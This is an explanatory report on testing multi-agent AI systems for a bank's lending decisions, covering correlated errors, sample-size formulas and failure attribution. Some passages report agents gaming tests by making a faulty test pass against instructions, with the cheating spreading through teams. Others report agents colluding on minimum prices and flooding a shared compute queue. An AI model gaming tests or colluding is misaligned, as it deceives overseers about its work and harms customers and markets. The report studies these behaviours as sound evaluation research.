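The agents stated their positions without giving reasons. Agents that exchange evidence may follow the majority more often or less often, so these percentages don't apply to a group that discusses loan files.

### Copying others and doing the opposite

Economists have long asked when individual mistakes affect a whole market. Actions are strategic complements if one person doing more of something gives others a reason to do more of it, and strategic substitutes if it gives them a reason to do less. Prices are often complements, because a firm usually gains by cutting its price when competitors cut theirs. Quantities are typically substitutes, because a firm usually gains by producing less when competitors produce more.

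Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, found that people with naive expectations have a disproportionate effect on the economy when choices are strategic complements, meaning that each person has reason to move in the same direction as the others. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, explain that better-informed people then gain by partly imitating the naive ones. Suppose 20% of sellers mistakenly charge €10 too much. The effect of this same mistake on the average price depends on how the other sellers respond. If they ignore it, the average is €2 too high. If they raise their own prices by 90 cents for every euro of error in the average, it ends up about €7.10 too high. If they instead lower their prices by 90 cents per euro, the error shrinks to about €1.20.

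Complements also reduce the loss from a mistake. A seller who charges too much loses little if everyone else has also raised prices, so the seller has less reason to correct the error.

In an experiment by Fehr and Tyran, groups of four people set prices that were strategic complements, meaning that each person's best price rose with the others' prices. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Prices fell fairly quickly when participants saw their payoffs in real terms, but very slowly when they saw the same payoffs as sums of money, although individuals confused the two only slightly. *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, small departures from rational expectations have large effects only when there are complements.

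Market rules can also produce good results from very poor components. Fehr and Tyran cite work by Gode and Sunder (1993) on double auctions, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. The traders were computer programs that made random offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. Under some conditions, the market still reached the efficient result that theory predicts for skilled competitors. The restriction explains much of this, because it allows a trade only if the buyer values the good at least as much as the seller does. Someone who tested only the traders' skill would have expected the market to fail.

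Fehr and Tyran object that other double auctions have produced systematically wrong prices, so a market's rules don't remove every individual error. Random traders also never react to one another. If investors buy a share because others are buying it, their actions are complements, and the market can amplify a mistake that would not grow among random traders.

### Identical choices, flooded queues and matched prices

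Copies of one model may make the same choice without influencing one another. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, Anthropic found that 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, each agent in a group had to create something impressive as its own project. More than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to one another. The agents would have gained by choosing differently, but that incentive reduces errors only if agents notice what the others are doing and respond to it.

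A tester can detect the risk of agents behaving uniformly by repeating the same task with a single agent. The same risk arises when separate employers use one hiring model. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in real use, where they will have different backgrounds and many won't be Claude models.

When Anthropic's agents competed for limited computing capacity, each could improve its chances by asking more often than the others, which gave the others a reason to ask more often too. They were soon sending requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Repeating the task with a single agent would not predict this behavior, because an agent with the queue to itself would have no reason to ask so often.

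Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion, but sellers with the same costs may also reach the same price by competing. To tell the two apart, a tester has to compare the matched price with the wholesale price and check whether agents undercut the others when doing so would win customers.

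### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents solving programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams had produced the earlier code themselves, so some of this difference may arise because accepted cheats were more common on problems where cheating was easier. Vaid avoided this problem in another experiment by choosing how many accepted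 cheats each agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% cheating rate is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because an added sentence said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence also cheated 44% of the time.

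Cheating rates without an example are a poor guide to the rates after one. GPT-4.1 cheated no more than GPT-5.6 Terra, and possibly less, when it saw no cheat, but it cheated much more after seeing one. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest rate in the first column could end up with the worse team. Claude Opus 5.5 responded in the opposite way to the others, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat.

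Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but mainly before the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents given the same warning, 20% cheated when the example of cheating they saw had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

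Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a bank can't assume that a rate of spread measured on one task will apply to its own.

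### Testing how one agent responds to others

In a large population, the most useful thing to measure about an agent is therefore how its choice changes with what others do. An agent's score when working alone often misses this, as it did in the hidden-profile experiment.

Suppose the bank's model is shown how other lenders' agents decided on the same applicant. The bank can take files that the model refuses about half the time, attach invented decisions by other lenders, and vary the share of refusals. If 60% of the others refuse and the model then refuses 55% of the time, its conformity is about 0.5 and a small majority will tend to shrink. If it refuses 65% of the time, its conformity is about 1.5 and the majority will tend to grow. In general, a small majority tends to grow if the model's probability of joining it is higher than the majority's current share.

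The bank should run every file twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and keep the other lenders' decisions the same. A model that treats men and women equally when it sees no decisions from other lenders may still follow their refusals of women more readily than their refusals of men, as Llama reacted differently to mirrored histories of Q and M. Once the bank has measured this response for each model in the market, it can simulate the population at its real size and check the simulation against a smaller population of real agents.

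## Testing the whole system: design and sample size

The bank should start with the cheapest tests, because their results can make the expensive ones smaller or unnecessary. The work has five steps.

1. Run every component on the same past applications. Keep the same records as for a majority vote, plus the prompts and the models' versions. These records give each component's error rate and the rate at which several fail together, but not how a component handles another's mistakes.
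2. Calculate what a vote, an average or a set of backups would have done with the saved answers. The result is exact for those applications if the components never see one another's output.
3. Run the real system wherever components interact, from the application form to the final decision. Only this step measures the error rate of a pipeline or a discussion, though it doesn't reveal the cause of the errors. A voting system also needs a short live run, to catch faults such as software that counts a missing answer as a refusal.
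4. Replace one component, or plant a known bias in it as Wu, Jiang and colleagues did, and measure how the system's results change. This gives the component's influence in this particular system, but not what happens when two components change together.
5. Repeat the tests after any change of model, prompt or connection. For a vote, the bank only has to run the new model and redo the calculation. In a pipeline, it also has to rerun every later stage.

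Complete records make mistakes easier to fix. Chen discovered a fault in the first marking program and could re-mark every answer from the records at no extra cost. But the records for all 67 models didn't include the prompts, so Chen couldn't use them to train a router.

*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) gives an example of the fourth step. The study first removes parts of the software around a language model, then gives the agent inconsistent information, and finally swaps the model. It runs each combination of set-up and prompt ten times.

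Changing one part at a time can hide how parts affect each other. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had an agent find and operate specialist scientific software in four tasks. They varied the information it received, its reasoning, the instructions to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model, and tested all 432 combinations on each task. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model, so a tester who gave more time to a weak, poorly informed agent would have concluded that time hardly matters. The number of combinations grows quickly, and even five parts with two versions each have 32. A bank that can't test them all should at least test the pairs of parts it expects to affect each other, such as a biased model and the judge that reviews its decisions.

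In the same experiment, the information given to the agent affected results more than model size did, which is a good reason to retest after changing the prompt.

### How many cases the bank needs

Suppose the bank wants to detect a three-point gap in accuracy between men and women, when accuracy is about 80%. The standard formula is

people per group = 2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap².

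The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The result is 0.32 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 2,800 men and 2,800 women. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. If the bank is measuring wrong refusals, only applicants who would have repaid count towards the total.

Comparing two systems takes fewer cases if both judge the same ones. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them, so

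cases needed ≈ share of cases where exactly one system is right × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference².

If exactly one of the two systems is right on 10% of cases, about 870 cases are enough to detect a three-point difference. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one would be right on 32% of cases, and the formula would again give 2,800.

| What the bank wants to find out | Assumption | Cases needed |
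|---|---|---|
| Whether accuracy differs by 3 points between men and women | 80% accuracy | 2,800 men and 2,800 women |
| Whether two systems differ by 3 points, using separate cases | 80% accuracy | 2,800 for each system |
| Whether two systems differ by 3 points, using the same cases | Exactly one is right on 10% of cases | 870 |
| Whether the system's gap between men and women is 3 points wider than a component's | Exactly one is right on 10% of cases | 1,750 men and 1,750 women |
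| Whether the all-wrong rate is below 1% | No joint failures occur | 368 |

The fourth row is the comparison that Madigan and colleagues made for income with 488 people in total.

The bank can pair two copies of one application that differ only in the name. It can't pair real applications from men and women this way, because they come from different people. If changing the name changes the decision on 4% of files, about 350 files are enough to detect a three-point effect. This test measures only how the system responds to names, so it would miss a gap that arises because, for example, the form leaves out a kind of income that more women have.

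Repeated runs can't replace new cases. If a system's results on the same file have a correlation of 0.8 between runs, five runs on one file give as much information about its overall error rate as single runs on 1.2 files, by the formula for the effective number of votes. The bank still needs some repeats to measure how much the system's results vary. In 42% of the configurations that Wiedmann and colleagues reran unchanged, some runs finished and others didn't. Reliable comparisons took about five runs per configuration.

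### When no failures occur

Suppose the bank's three models are never all wrong on 130 applications. The usual margin of error is zero in this case, which wrongly suggests certainty. An exact confidence limit, also called a Clopper-Pearson limit, instead asks how high the true rate could be before a result this good became very unlikely. With no failures in n cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is

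1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If the bank sees no joint failures in 130 applications, the upper confidence limit on the joint failure rate is 2.8%. If the true rate were that high, the bank would see no joint failures in 130 applications 2.5% of the time. To get the limit below 1%, the bank needs 368 applications without a joint failure, or about 555 if one occurs.

### Many systems built from a few models

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. If many systems share a few models or tasks, a study of them can provide much less evidence than the number of systems suggests. Kim, Gu and colleagues had 260 results from nine models and six benchmarks. When they allowed results on the same benchmark to be related, some standard errors grew by a factor of up to 2.9, and an increase that large is equivalent to having about an eighth as much data. On two of the benchmarks, each combination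 of model and arrangement was tested on only 20 tasks, so its success rate had a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

A tester can allow for this by treating everything that shares a model or a task as one cluster when calculating margins of error. With only six clusters, even the corrected margins are rough, and adding more arrangements of the same models doesn't help much.

### Testing whether predictions work

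A bank that wants to predict system failures from component data should first test how accurate such predictions are. It can build many systems, write down a predicted failure rate for each, and only then run them. It should compare the prediction errors with those of a simple baseline, such as the average failure rate of systems it has already tested. If predictions from component data are no more accurate than the baseline, the bank has no reason to collect the data for this purpose.

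The test systems also have to differ from the development systems in the same way that the bank's later systems will. Ten models can form 120 groups of three. If the bank sets some groups aside at random, the models in them will almost certainly also appear in the groups it used to develop its predictions. To find out whether its predictions work for new models, the bank could develop them on the 20 groups formed from six of the models and test them on the 4 groups formed from the other four. The remaining 96 groups mix models from both sets. In one test, *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts early in a run whether an agent will succeed, similarly removes all training data from agents that use the same model as the agent it is judging.

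How well predictions perform can depend on whether the tester holds out configurations or whole tests. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) predicted which configurations would pass tests of controlling a microscope. The AUC (the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure) was about 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, for entirely new tests. The predictions had relied mostly on how hard each test was.

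Kim, Gu and colleagues compared their full equation for predicting success rates with a simpler version that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. On held-out combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, the full equation explained 37.3% of the variation in success rates and the simpler version explained 36.0%, so their measurements of how agents coordinate added very little. But the full equation picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 54% for a choice based on capability alone.

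This predictive ability didn't carry over to newer models. For three models that weren't used to fit the equation, it predicted that a coordinator plus discussion would be best, with a success rate of 56%. The actual rates were 39% to 44%, and this arrangement wasn't the best for any of the three. Over all 15 predictions for these models, the average error was 7.7 percentage points. Always predicting 32%, the earlier models' average as single agents on this benchmark, would have given an average error of 10 points.

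Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had more success with coding agents that consist of one language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They estimated an ability for each model and each scaffold, and a difficulty for each task, then predicted

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)).

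Adding the two abilities worked well for new pairings of familiar models and scaffolds. The AUC was 0.93 on one benchmark and 0.92 on another, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. But Ge and colleagues estimated these abilities from the results of other complete agents, not from tests of the parts alone, and they left out agents with more than one model.

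Another approach is to predict a large system's performance from small versions of it. *AIRA_2* (2026) used results with one and two subagents to predict how a research agent would perform with eight, with an error of 3.6 percentile points. The prediction also needed a scaling parameter from earlier results with another model. This is encouraging for small trials of a complete system, but the paper tested the prediction at only one held-out size.

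None of these studies predicted group disparity. Li and Hai's test of voting committees is closer to what the bank needs, because it predicted wrong approvals and refusals from the models' own errors. But it used new cases with the same 28 models, so it doesn't show how well predictions work for an untested model.

### Finding the part responsible for a failure

When a system fails its test, the bank has to find out what to repair. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a list of 14 failure types in three categories: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. They applied it to 1,642 traces (step-by-step records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language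 model that applied the labels scored 0.77.

A fault in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs too. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents needlessly repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking was a much better sign of failure, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The bank should therefore label some successful runs as well, preferably without telling the annotators which runs succeeded.

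A small sample of failures is enough to find the common types. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category and about 81% of the detailed types, but finding 99% of the detailed types took 2,000 runs. The rarest types included sycophancy and poor sharing of information, which a bank might particularly want to know about.

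Failure attribution goes further by trying to identify the agent and the step that caused a particular failure. It usually looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The decisive error occurs when an agent misreads this result as Quincy and Honolulu, a mistake that ends up in the final answer.

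Current methods often identify the agent that caused a failure but usually miss the step that caused it. In one set of tests in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), they identified the right agent in 52% to 69% of cases and the right step in only 23% to 38%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 53% for agents and 19% for steps when a language model directly screened failures from a hand-designed system. Guo and colleagues checked how each agent used the information it had received, which improved step accuracy by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points over direct questioning. Using several language models as judges may not establish the cause, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models given identical inputs can give different explanations for why a run failed.

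When people work out the cause of a failure afterwards, the correct answer is often uncertain. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 such failures. Natural failures may be harder to explain, because several small mistakes can contribute to them.

The idea of a decisive error also works poorly for some systems. If all three of the bank's models wrongly refuse an applicant, correcting any one of them leaves the majority unchanged, so no single error is decisive. If exactly two are wrong, correcting either would reverse the decision, and under the definition the error of whichever model answered first counts as decisive. For systems that use votes or backups, it is more useful to look for a common cause of the errors.

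In a pipeline or discussion, the bank can use attribution to draw up a short list of suspect steps and then test each one. It corrects the step, reruns everything after it several times, and then does the same number of reruns without the correction. It needs the uncorrected reruns for comparison because, if the system fails on this file only half the time, even an irrelevant correction would appear to work in half of the reruns.

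### What component tests are good for

Full-system tests are still uncommon. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that the safety documents published with new models contain almost no multi-agent tests. Cost is one obstacle. Ge and colleagues cite an average cost of $350 to $500 for running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. At that price, running ten agents separately would cost $3,500 to $5,000, and running all 120 possible groups of three from those ten would cost at least $42,000 to $60,000, or five times as much with five repeats. By comparison, Chen's experiments cost about $270 in total, because the models mostly answered short questions and Chen could calculate the votes from saved answers.

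Component tests are therefore a good way to choose which systems to test in full. The bank can drop a model that often refuses creditworthy applicants on realistic files, or one that nearly always makes the same mistakes as another. It shouldn't drop a model for being a point or two worse than the rest, because that model may correct the others' mistakes.

Information about the parts can also replace the first few tests of a new system. Ge and colleagues estimated an agent's ability on SWE-bench Verified from its model and scaffold, and this was about as accurate as estimating it by testing the agent on ten randomly chosen problems. After about 40 problems, starting with the estimate from the parts no longer made much difference.

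Saved component results also help locate the fault when a system fails. If the bank's discussion group wrongly refuses an applicant whom all three models had approved separately, the fault arose in the discussion. If all three had already refused the applicant, the bank should first check what the models had in common, starting with the form.
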